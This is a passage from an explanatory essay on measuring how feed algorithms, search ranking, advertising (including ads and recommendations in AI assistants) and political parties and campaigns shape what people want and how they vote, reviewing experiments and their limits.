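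Researchers are usually open about this limit. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger quotes a concession from studies of Meta's platforms that "our design cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning what would happen if everybody's feed changed and people adjusted. He complains that such caveats amount to saying that readers can't learn what they want to know from a study. That is fair if they want to know what social media has done to a country, but the experiment is the right one for someone deciding whether to change one user's feed while everything else stays the same.

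People may also have been exposed to the optimizer before an experiment begins. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) took users of the social network X who had been reading posts in chronological order and moved a random group of them to the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Afterwards, 25.2% of this group thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. The produced share is about 22%. The team also ran the experiment in reverse, with people who already used the algorithmic feed. Of those who kept it, 23.4% held this view, compared with 22.4% of those who switched to the chronological feed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

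Part of the reason seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. The two sets of users had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may also have differed in how easily posts could sway them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a switch-off experiment as a measure of everything an optimizer has done. Such an experiment shows what people would think if the shaping stopped now, which might be quite different from what they would think if it had never started.

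### Performative power

The produced share concerns something an optimizer has already done. A regulator may also want to know how far a platform could move its users if it chose to. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this. One first specifies a population of users U, the behaviour z to track, and the set F of actions open to the platform, such as changes to a ranking algorithm. For each action f, one works out how far each user's behaviour would move from where it is now, and averages this distance over all the users. Performative power is the largest average that any available action could achieve:

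P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is user u's current behaviour and z_f(u) is what it would be under action f. E is the expected value, since people's behaviour is partly random. Distances are never negative, so users who move in opposite directions do not cancel out the way they would in a comparison of totals. If switching brands counts as a distance of 1, each bottled-water brand has a performative power of at least 0.10, because 10 of the 100 buyers would switch if it stopped advertising.

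The figure is "at least" 0.10 because some other action might move more people. Testing any one action therefore gives a lower bound, which makes the measure practical. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) tested a few actions available to Google's search engine, without Google's help. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results over five months, covering about 57,000 searches. Moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Combining a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes reduced clicks by up to 66%.

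Since these losses are relative to the clicks the result received at the top, the 42% is also a produced share, meaning the part of the top result's clicks that depends on being first rather than second. Much of this may be reasonable behaviour by people who have learned that Google usually puts the best page first. But it means that clicks partly reflect Google's own ranking, so Google cannot treat them as independent confirmation that the ranking was right.

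A company that predicts its users' behaviour can improve its predictions by learning how people already behave, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the most a company can gain from steering is proportional to its performative power. If that power is close to zero, the company has almost nothing to gain from steering.

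High performative power does not prove harm, and Hardt and colleagues say that showing harm takes further argument. A search engine that could send millions of people to a fraudulent pharmacy could also send them to a reliable one, and its measured power would be the same in both cases. The measurement also depends on which actions the investigator includes. A company could look weak if the investigator left out the action that would affect its users most.

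### Common errors

Short follow-up can make an effect look too large or too small. A sale in March may persuade a family to replace a washing machine they would otherwise have replaced in June. A study that ends in April counts that purchase as produced by the sale, but a year-long study does not. Short follow-up can also underestimate effects that build slowly, as when a gift becomes a custom. In the X experiment, opinions on current issues moved within seven weeks but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift.

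Selective dropout can make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose that 60 of a chatbot's 100 users approve of its answers. The company makes it pushier, and 20 of the 40 users who disapproved stop using it. Approval rises from 60% to 75% (60 of the remaining 80 users), although nobody has changed their mind. Any study that surveys people twice runs this risk. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 22.7% of the participants asked to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept the same feed, and the team had to check that this difference did not explain its results.

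Spillovers occur when shaping affects people in the comparison group. They often hide part of an effect. If households that saw a campaign recommend the product to friends in the control town, purchases rise there too and the campaign looks weaker than it was. But spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If only one of the bottled-water brands advertises and wins 10 buyers from its rival, it sells to 60 people and its rival to 40. An analyst who used the rival's sales as the counterfactual would credit the campaign with 20 buyers, because each person who switched counts twice. To extend the effect of a page layout from single viewers to a whole population, Hardt and colleagues assume that what one viewer sees does not affect what another watches, which is doubtful for videos that people share.

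A changed belief is also easy to mistake for a changed want, because either can produce the same sales figure. Suppose the 3 households in the invented town bought a detergent because they believed the campaign's claim that it works in cold water. The produced share is 9% whether the claim was true or false, and it would also be 9% if the campaign had only made the brand seem glamorous. If the claim was false, a researcher could tell some of the buyers so and see whether they keep buying the detergent. Buyers who stop had probably acted on the belief, while those who continue may have come to like the brand or may just buy it out of habit.

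## Measuring what advertising does to demand

Galbraith claimed that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising. Researchers have since measured how sales respond when firms advertise more or less, and for established brands the response is usually small. But most of these studies look at one brand at a time. There is much less evidence on whether advertising changes how much people want altogether, which is what Galbraith was writing about.

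### What an advertisement might do

Economists have three main accounts of how advertising raises sales. On the informative account, people learn from an advertisement that a product exists, what it costs or what it does. Their tastes stay the same, and they buy because they now know of something that suits them. On the persuasive account, the advertisement changes their tastes. In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman set out a well-known model in which a consumer ranks the same goods differently after a campaign.

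In the third account, advertising is a complement to the product. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists should try to explain behaviour without assuming that tastes change, and Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed this idea in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993). Someone may enjoy a soft drink more after seeing glamorous people drink it, just as she may enjoy bread more with butter, without any change in her tastes.

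The informative account predicts that advertising mainly affects people who don't yet know the product, while the other two predict that it also affects people who know the product well. Information about alternatives should often make buyers more sensitive to price, while a glamorous image should make them less so.

A rise in total sales after a campaign fits all three accounts. The persuasive and complementary accounts are especially hard to separate. Suppose a consumer values a basket of goods x at u0(x) without advertising and at u1(x) with it. Dixit and Norman would say that her tastes changed from u0 to u1. Becker and Murphy would say that her tastes never changed, and would describe them with a single function U(x, A), where A is the amount of advertising, U(x, 0) = u0(x) and U(x, 1) = u1(x). Both descriptions predict the same purchases at every price. Only a choice about the advertising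 itself, such as paying to avoid it, could give evidence for one over the other.

This dispute matters a great deal in judging whether the buyer is better off. It doesn't affect the produced share, because on all three accounts the sale would not have happened without the campaign.

The informative account is easier to test. In *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising* (2001), Daniel Ackerberg studied Yoplait 150, a yogurt that reached American shops in 1987. He had records of what households bought and which of the yogurt's television commercials they had seen. If the commercials worked by giving the yogurt an attractive image, they should have influenced households that had tried it as well as those that had not. Ackerberg found that they mainly influenced households that had never bought it, and concluded that their main effect was to inform.

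The test is clever, but it does not separate true information from false. A commercial that wrongly promised a delicious yogurt would also work only on people who had not tasted it. The test requires repeat purchases, too. Most people buy very few engagement rings, so a researcher could not easily compare novices with experienced buyers.

### Television advertising for established brands

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on individual brands. It covers 288 of the best-selling packaged goods in American shops from 2010 to 2014, including Gatorade and Chobani yogurt.

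The main difficulty was that firms advertise where and when they expect to sell. An ice-cream maker that advertises in July will see sales rise in July even if the commercials have no effect. The researchers got around this by relying on how firms buy television time. Firms buy as much as 80% of it well in advance, often in bulk, and the slots left over vary between local markets for reasons that have little to do with demand for a particular yogurt. So the researchers looked at whether a store sold more in weeks when its area happened to receive more advertising than normal for the season and month.

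This method works as long as firms don't aim their advertising at brief local changes in demand. As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising. The results were nearly the same.

The researchers reported an elasticity for each brand, which is the percentage change in sales from a 1% increase in advertising. They assumed that an advertisement's effect lasts up to a year and fades by 10% a week. The median elasticity was 0.014, so a typical brand that advertised 10% more would sell only about 0.14% more. The mean was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the brands with the most precise estimates, the median was even lower, so noisy data alone do not explain these results.

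Without a correction for where and when firms advertise, the median elasticity would have been 0.030. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from firms advertising where people were already inclined to buy. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, perhaps partly because journals preferred to publish large effects. The most comparable earlier studies, randomised experiments from the 1980s, found an average of 0.05 for established products.

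Most of the advertising also seems to have lost money. If a manufacturer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, the median brand lost 57 cents of every dollar it spent on television, compared with not advertising at all. About a third of brands made money. These figures are uncertain, and for 58% of brands the data could not establish whether their television advertising as a whole made or lost money. There was stronger evidence that firms were advertising too much at the margin.

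Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overstate the effects of advertising because they fear for their jobs, or may sincerely believe estimates that ignore targeting. Either explanation would weaken Galbraith's argument from the size of advertising budgets.

The study covers only television advertising for well-known products, so it provides little evidence about new, unknown brands. It also doesn't settle the question for television. *Leveraging Large-Scale Granular Single-Source Data for TV Advertising* uses a different source of chance variation, the timing of commercials within a show. Advertisers choose the show, but the network decides when each commercial runs and generally rotates advertisers to be fair. The paper concludes that television is still a viable mass medium for advertisers.

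### Search advertising and the problem of noise

A firm can experiment with its own advertising. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis describe several experiments they ran at the online marketplace eBay. eBay was paying search engines to show its advertisements, including to people who had typed "eBay" into the search box. In one test, it stopped buying these brand advertisements on Microsoft's MSN but kept buying them on Google.

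Clicks from MSN to eBay were 5.6% lower after the advertisements stopped. But traffic rises and falls with the season, so Blake and colleagues used eBay's clicks from Google as a control. They concluded that the brand advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit. This makes sense because people who search for eBay by name already intend to go there, and without the advertisement they can click the free link instead.

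Advertisements that appeared when people searched for other words did influence new and infrequent users. But most of the money was spent on showing them to frequent users, whose purchases the advertisements did not change, so the average return was negative. The people who responded were mostly those who knew the product least, like Ackerberg's yogurt buyers.

eBay's previous methods had made the advertising look far more effective, because people who click on advertisements also tend to be people who are about to buy.

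Even a proper experiment may not measure the return on advertising precisely enough to be useful. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) examined 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could leave a firm unsure whether a campaign had earned a healthy profit or lost half its cost.

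The reason is that people's purchases vary enormously compared with the cost of advertising to them. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of individual sales is commonly ten times the average. Suppose that customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and that an advertisement costs 10 cents per person. If the firm keeps half of each sale as profit, the campaign breaks even when it raises average spending by 20 cents. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

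100 × √(2/n) dollars

To bring the standard error down to 10 cents, so that a 20-cent effect is two standard errors from zero, the firm needs 2 million people in each group. Even then, it can only distinguish a campaign that breaks even from one that does nothing.

This should make people cautious about reading "no significant effect" as "no effect". It also means a firm can believe for years in an advertising strategy that doesn't work, or abandon one that does.

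### From brands to total consumption

Advertising as a whole could have a large effect on what people want even if each brand's advertising has a small one. Shapiro and colleagues estimated what happens when one brand changes its advertising while its competitors keep theirs the same. As with the two bottled-water brands, such an estimate can miss demand that rivals create together, and it can include sales that one brand takes from another.

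Estimates of how a brand's sales respond to its main competitor's advertising might help show whether advertising creates new demand or takes sales from rivals. Shapiro and colleagues found that these responses were centred on zero but varied widely, so a rival's campaign seemed to help some brands and hurt others. Sales taken from many smaller rivals would also be hard to detect.

Advertising's effect on total consumption is difficult to measure because whole countries rarely stop advertising. Divided Germany provided something close to an experiment. Most East Germans could watch West German television, including its commercials, but about a tenth of the population lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills. In a survey of young people, 66% of those in districts with reception watched Western channels every day, compared with 6% in the district of Dresden. East German television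 carried no advertising until shortly before reunification in 1990, when Western goods became widely available in areas with and without reception.

Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, compared the 1993 purchases of more than 9,000 East German households. Total spending was 0.8% lower in areas that had received Western television than in areas that had not (95% confidence interval about −3.5% to +1.8%). Households in the areas with Western television did not have higher incomes either, as they might have if they had worked longer to afford what they had seen. But for each extra minute a day that West German television had devoted to advertising a category of goods, such as cleaning products, they spent 1.5% more on that category than households in the other areas. By 1998 this difference had disappeared.

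Bursztyn and Cantoni take their result on total spending as evidence against Galbraith. It is good evidence that decades of exposure to advertising did not leave people with a lasting urge to consume more. But both groups could watch the same commercials by the end of 1990, so comparing them cannot show how much either group would have spent in 1993 without any advertising. Bursztyn and Cantoni also acknowledge that an effect on total spending might have faded by then, or that households might have been unable to afford to spend more.

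American evidence from the early years of television points the other way. The federal government issued no new station licences from 1948 to 1952, which left some counties with television and others without. Total retail sales rose by 3–4% more in the counties that had it, and cars accounted for a third of the difference. But viewers saw programmes as well as commercials, and a comedy about a suburban family with a new car may also have made them want one.

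### A model of an economy without advertising

Another approach is to fit a mathematical model of the economy to data and then remove advertising from the model. Molinari and Turino did this for the United States in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*. Their model assumes, as Dixit and Norman did, that advertising changes tastes. A household's satisfaction depends on c − B for each good, where c is how much the household consumes and B is a quantity that advertising can raise. When B rises, the same consumption gives less satisfaction. This is very close to Galbraith's picture of production filling a void that it has created.

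A firm's own advertising raises B for its product, and its rivals' advertising lowers it. If all firms advertise equally,

B = (1 − γ) × g

Here g is the effect a firm's advertising would have if its rivals did not advertise, and γ measures how far rival campaigns cancel out. If γ is 1, they cancel completely, and advertising does not increase the desire to consume. If γ is 0, every campaign adds its full effect to total demand.

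Molinari and Turino estimated γ from how American advertising, consumption, investment, output and working hours moved together between 1976 and 2006. They got 0.59, with a 90% interval from 0.35 to 0.82, so about 40% of advertising's effect on demand remains after competition between firms. They then compared the economy with an otherwise identical one in which advertising was banned. In the long run, advertising raised consumption by 6.8% and working hours by 11%, because people worked more to pay for what they had come to want.

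Households in the model end up worse off, judged by their tastes either with or without advertising, because the extra work outweighs the extra consumption. This result fits Galbraith's criticism of advertising, but the model had little chance of producing a favorable one, because it assumes that ads make people dissatisfied with what they have and leaves out any useful information ads might provide.

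The results are also very imprecise. The 90% intervals run from 0.4% to 17.3% for the rise in consumption and from 1.6% to 25.3% for the rise in working hours. The results depend heavily on γ. When Molinari and Turino set γ to 1, advertising reduced consumption by 1.6%, because it took workers away from making other things.

A more serious problem is how the model determines the strength of advertising. It assumes that firms advertise until another dollar would no longer pay for itself, then sets the strength of advertising high enough to justify what they actually spend. If most brands spend too much, as Shapiro and colleagues found, this method exaggerates the effect. The model implies that a 1% increase in accumulated advertising raises consumption by about 0.10%, seven times the response Shapiro and colleagues found in the typical brand's own sales. Packaged goods are only part of consumption,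 so both figures could be right, but the gap is good reason to suspect that 6.8% is too high.

### Advertising and recommendations in AI assistants

AI assistants now carry advertising too. OpenAI reported in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) that ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, and that in October the company introduced a new visual ad format and more tools for measuring the effects of ads. Osmundson reported in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (2026) that advertisers were paying $3 to $22 per click, and that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the difference.

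Early commercial results were mostly disappointing. In August, MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reported that many advertising agencies were not getting the performance they had expected. *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.* (Southern, 2026) described American data in which visits from ChatGPT advertisements brought in a fraction of the revenue per visit that paid search did, and most of the advertisers saw no sales from them. *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026) reported an exception, in which the company that owns the financial site BestMoney credited ChatGPT advertisements with more than 1% of its finance conversions.

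These figures count sales that followed a click, so, like eBay's previous methods, they include sales to people who would have bought anyway. They can also miss sales, such as when someone sees a brand in ChatGPT and goes directly to its website a week later. Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of BestMoney's owner, told Constantin that firms should measure "lift, not last click", meaning the additional sales that advertising causes.

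An assistant's ordinary answers can also influence purchases without anyone paying for the influence. For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, such as running shoes and hotel chains, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. The two American models markedly favoured American brands and places, while DeepSeek, the Chinese model, was more balanced. This held across different kinds of simulated customer, from the budget-conscious to the health-conscious. The audit measured recommendations rather than purchases, and a shopper may ignore a recommendation or may already have preferred the American brand.

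Records of real conversations give more direct evidence about shoppers, but they usually end before the purchase. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) analysed 67 conversations in which people were considering buying something. The assistant suggested options, places to buy or conditional preferences in 78% of them. It never advised anyone to delay the purchase or give up the idea. This bears on Galbraith's argument, because an assistant that helps people choose between products but never suggests buying nothing could raise total demand even if it treats every brand fairly.

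Sixty-seven conversations are too few to support strong conclusions, though. The sample came from the database of Aiso, the company where Tannenbaum works, and an AI system classified the conversations without human validation. The most recent conversation was from July 2025. Tannenbaum says the data cannot support a causal estimate of persuasion because they do not include what people went on to buy. *Straight to the Product* (2026) uses a richer panel that links conversations with assistants to searches and browsing. The panel can show the route shoppers take, but people who consult an assistant first may differ from other shoppers in many ways.

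Randomisation can solve that problem. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the products as sponsored. One group of participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored products higher. A second used a chatbot that displayed them first but described them neutrally, and a third used a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose them. If promotion had no effect, participants would choose sponsored products about 20% of the time, which provides a baseline for measuring its effect.

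The experiment's "persuasion rate" is the percentage of participants who chose a sponsored product, which differs from the rate DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced. For instance, if 20% of participants would have chosen a sponsored product without persuasion, a reported rate of 60% would be 40/80, or 50%, on DellaVigna and Kaplan's definition. Persuasion would have produced 40/60, or two thirds, of the sponsored choices.

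Participants chose again after the researchers told them about the sponsorship, which helps show whether they stood by their first choice. But everyone was choosing between products, so the experiment cannot show whether a persuasive chatbot makes people buy more in total. Choosing a product in a study is also different from buying one with one's own money. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public estimate from a randomised trial in the market of how many additional purchases assistants cause.

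### Estimates for a brand, a category and all advertising

Two methods give a rough estimate of the share of a single established brand's sales that advertising produces. The median brand in the television study spent 2.8% of its sales revenue on television advertising. With a 30% profit margin and a loss of 57 cents on the dollar, each dollar of advertising brought in 43 cents of profit, and so about $1.42 of sales. At that rate, advertising produced about 4% of the brand's sales. The second method uses the researchers' formula, with the median elasticity and the median amount of advertising, to predict how much sales would drop if advertising fell to zero. This gives about 8%.

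The two answers differ because each combines medians that may come from different brands. Both also depend on what happens close to zero advertising, where the formula is least reliable. Still, it is reasonable to guess that a well-known packaged product's own television advertising accounts for between nothing and a tenth of its sales. The guess would be much too low for some new brands, and it doesn't include other kinds of marketing.

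The German study provides an example for one product category, body and mouth care, which West German television advertised for nearly three minutes a day. At 1.5% more spending per daily minute, households that had been able to watch it spent about 4% more on these products in 1993 than they would have if the category had not been advertised. This is an estimate of the effect that past advertising still had after three years. It does not show how much toothpaste people would buy if all toothpaste advertising stopped, and there is no good general figure for that. The effect of stopping probably varies a lot between products, since people who see no advertisements still need to clean their teeth but might never think of buying mouthwash.

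No reliable estimate is possible for all advertising together. Molinari and Turino's central result implies that advertising produces about 6% of American consumption, with a range from less than 1% to 15%, but only if advertising works by making people dissatisfied and firms spend the right amount on it. The German and early American comparisons are compatible with an effect of a few per cent or with none. Even a few per cent of consumption would be an enormous amount of spending, but it would be far from showing that people want most of what they buy because of advertising.

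## Measuring what parties and campaigns do to voter opinion

Sixteen years before Galbraith published *The Affluent Society*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter made a similar claim about politics. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that politicians and interest groups can use advertisers' methods to shape the will of the people and, within wide limits, to create it. He called the result "largely not a genuine but a manufactured will", which cannot drive the political process because that process produces it.

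Later research supports him better on policy opinions than on votes. Parties can greatly change their supporters' opinions about particular policies, but campaigns have much more trouble changing how people vote in a general election, at least in the last weeks before it.

### What Schumpeter claimed

Schumpeter wrote that shoppers learn from experience and that housewives are hard to fool about food or clothes. People also have definite wishes about their own trade, their own town and any policy that directly affects their income. But he thought national and international questions feel much less real to them, and that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. He concluded that repeated assertion sways such a citizen more than argument does, and that politics lacks the check that eventually stops people from buying a bad cigarette.

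Two testable predictions follow from this. Leaders should be able to move opinion without giving good reasons, and doing so should be harder when people have a personal stake in the policy.

Schumpeter also conceded that a wish is genuine if people have it independently of current attempts to manufacture it, even if earlier propaganda helped to form it. By this definition, a voter's loyalty to a party is genuine even if the party spent decades building it. An experiment that tests a new speech or leaflet cannot measure the effect of that earlier work.

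He wrote mostly about persuasion, but a party in government can also change voters' circumstances. In 1981 the political scientists Patrick Dunleavy and Hugh Ward distinguished between parties that accommodate voters' preferences, by moving towards what voters already want, and parties that shape those preferences, sometimes with the powers of the state. A well-known example began in 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government in Britain gave public housing tenants the right to buy their homes at a large discount. A tenant who became an owner had new reasons to care about house prices and mortgage rates, and fewer to care about rents. If that made her more likely to vote Conservative, the government had influenced her vote without persuading her.

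It is hard to know how often this happened. The tenants who bought may have leaned Conservative already, so comparing their votes with those of other tenants would exaggerate the effect. By Bowles's test, the new owner's preferences may not have changed, since she might vote as a tenant again if she went back to renting.

### Letters from state legislators

Voters and their representatives often agree, which could mean that representatives follow voters or that voters follow representatives. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) tested the second possibility with eight Democratic legislators from one Midwestern state. Interviewers first asked the legislators' constituents about four issues, chosen because the legislator's position was likely to be unpopular in the district. The legislators then sent these voters official letters whose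 content the researchers varied at random. The letters took positions only on issues where the recipient disagreed with the legislator or had no opinion. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers called again for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

The first study, in 2013, involved one legislator. Interviewers surveyed 1,210 voters in his district and dropped the 64 who already agreed with him on all four issues. Of the other 1,146, about half received a letter stating his position and the rest received nothing. The interviewers reached 395 people again, or 33% of those they had first surveyed. A letter made voters 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him on the issue it discussed.

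These letters included short arguments, so voters might have found the arguments convincing or might simply have adopted the legislator's position. To separate these explanations, a second study in 2014 used three kinds of letter from seven other legislators. A control letter took no position. A short policy letter stated a position and added little more than an assurance that it would have "a positive impact". A long policy letter gave extensive reasons. The one on a proposed state pension plan, for example, described the success of the existing plan for public employees and the number of Americans with no retirement savings.

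This time the interviewers reached 41% of the voters again, which gave a sample of more than 1,000. Broockman and Butler scored disagreement with the legislator as 0, indecision as 0.5 and agreement as 1. Compared with the control letter, the short letter moved opinion towards the legislator by 0.039. The long letter moved it by 0.022, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two policy letters could also be due to chance, so the long letter's arguments probably did no harm, but there is no sign that they helped, and many people may not have read them.

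The average effect of 0.039 includes everyone who threw the letter away. The short letter raised the share of voters who could name their legislator's position by only 11 percentage points. If it worked entirely by telling people that position, those who learned it moved by about 0.36 on average, or more than a third of the scale. This estimate is rough because both numbers behind it are uncertain, but it suggests that the letters had a large effect on a few people.

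Voters who disagreed with the legislator did not seem to hold it against him. In the first study, receiving a letter with a position they opposed made them 13.5 points more likely to approve of him, perhaps because they liked hearing from him at all. The second study controlled for this by sending everyone a letter. Approval was then about the same whether or not the letter took a position the voter had opposed, and any drop was unlikely to be more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

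These results fit Schumpeter's first prediction well. But the legislators were little known, and only a fifth of the control group in the second study had heard of theirs. No opponent wrote to the same voters to disagree. Re-interview rates were also low. The groups that interviewers reached again had similar opinions before the letters went out, which makes the comparison between them reasonably fair. But older voters were easier to reach, and the same effects might not hold among people who never answered the phone.

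Adopting a legislator's position can also be sensible, since voters may assume that someone who works on pensions all year knows more about the subject than they do. Broockman and Butler could not tell how much of the effect came from this kind of trust.

### When a party reverses its position

A national party is much better known than a state legislator, and it can repeat its message for months. Voters may follow the position of a party or leader without hearing an argument for it, so political scientists call information about that position a party cue. The Danish prime minister's speech against early retirement gave voters such a cue. Slothuus and Bisgaard also studied an earlier reversal, in 2010, when the government cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two. Among voters of the two parties that had changed their position, average support for the cut rose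 from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Aarhus BSS.

Researchers usually start measuring too late to study a reversal like this. Slothuus expected the financial crisis to force Danish parties to propose unpopular cuts, so the panel included questions about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them. The researchers then interviewed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011. On both issues, voters whose party reversed its position moved about 15 percentage points toward the new position, compared with similar citizens whose party did not. Some went from opposing a cut to supporting it. Because the researchers followed the same people, the shift cannot be explained by supporters leaving or joining the party.

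Slothuus and Bisgaard describe the effects as durable, but the panel covered only 2010 and 2011, so the evidence covers only months. Effects in survey experiments can fade much faster. In *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, American adults saw party cues on five policy issues, and about half of the effect remained three days later. This may be because an experiment gives the cue once, while a real party keeps defending its new policy and its supporters keep hearing about it. In *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, Slothuus and Petersen also studied the two Danish reversals and found that public opinion polarised along party lines.

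*Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, 2025) tested whether left-wing voters would accept a welfare cut from their own side. In December 2020, Finland's centre-left government decided to phase out a scheme that let older workers who lost their jobs draw earnings-related benefits until they retired. The study compared the same people's opinions three months before the decision and two months after it. Support for the cut rose by 13.3% of the scale among government voters and 4.3% among opposition voters. The government parties' influence might account for the difference of about nine points.

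That estimate is less secure than the Danish one. The largest opposition parties were split on the cut, so some opposition voters also received a cue to support it. The second questionnaire also told everyone that parliament had approved the reform, and some people may have accepted a decision they could no longer prevent. With only two rounds of interviews, the researchers could not check whether the two groups' opinions had been moving in parallel beforehand.

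But the study is a useful test of Schumpeter's second prediction, because employed people aged 55 to 63 had a direct interest in keeping the benefit. Their opinions shifted about as much as everyone else's. The results were more mixed in *Party over Pocketbook?* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021), which examined a Danish pay dispute. Party cues influenced opinion even when people's own pay was at stake, but they mostly tempered extreme demands and did not turn people against their own interests. A personal stake seems to limit how far a party can lead its supporters, but not to make them immune to its influence.

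Parties do not always have much influence. *Do voters follow?* (2021) tracked Norwegian opinion before, during and after the government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging, and found that party cues played only a modest role. Even the large Danish effects do not account for most of voters' support, since average support for abolishing early retirement was already 0.69 among the prime minister's voters before he spoke. Earlier political leadership may have helped produce that support, but the panel could not measure this.

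### Campaign contact in general elections

Campaigns instead try to change which candidate people vote for. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 American field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising, including nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in general elections is zero.

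In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months before a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. At the upper end of the interval, it would be one in 175.

Few of these experiments had measured the effects of personal conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran new ones with Working America, a canvassing organisation, during elections in 2015 and 2016. The organisation first recruited voters for long online surveys that seemed unrelated to the canvassing. Canvassers then visited these voters and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one. Kalla and Broockman compared only people who had answered the door, so the results did not depend on who was at home. With these studies included, personal contact near a general election had an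 average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

The canvassers were competent, but they rarely got people to switch candidates. They raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, and they raised turnout in North Carolina by about two points in the 2016 general election.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Contact often works when a campaign makes it long before election day and measures the effect immediately. But the effect fades, and repeating the same contact near the election does not bring it back. Three sets of results show the pattern, in percentage points of support for the candidate:

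| Campaign contact | Early contact, measured soon afterwards | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television advertising for Rick Perry, candidate for governor of Texas | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The estimated effects are clearly different from zero only for early contact measured soon afterwards. The effect of Perry's advertisements disappeared within a week. A campaign that tested its message in the spring could therefore badly misjudge how many votes it would win in November.

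The second exception occurs when a candidate has an unusually unpopular position and the opposing side spends heavily on finding voters who would object to it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters corrected this belief and moved the vote by about four points. Most campaigns cannot copy this method, because most voters do not answer surveys.

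An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions among different voters. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters seemed to respond favourably and white voters unfavourably, and the canvassers' organisation then removed many white voters from its list. But Kalla and Broockman found no consistent pattern of such reactions across elections, and they warn that the few positive results near election day could be flukes.

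Campaigns have more effect on votes when ballots carry no party labels. Contact moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average in party primaries was 4.5 points, but that estimate is much less certain (interval −1.4 to 10.4).

A three-point effect can easily decide a result. Suppose that a ballot measure passes with 51% of the vote after its supporters contacted half the voters. If each contact had the average effect, the measure would have received about 49.4% without the campaign and failed. The campaign produced only about 3% of the yes votes, which is almost negligible when estimating how popular the measure is but matters when judging whether a majority would have supported it anyway.

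The amount a party spends on a campaign is a poor guide to how many votes it gained. Kalla and Broockman point out that the firms and consultants who say campaign advertising has large effects profit from selling it. A party in a very close race might also sensibly spend a fortune to gain a tenth of a percentage point.

Campaigns spend much of their money on television and online advertising, where Kalla and Broockman had the least evidence. They guess that the effect there is also zero, but Spenkuch and Toniatti found that television advertising shifted presidential vote shares, which is a good reason to be less confident about this guess than about mail or canvassing.

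### Why parties move opinions more easily than votes

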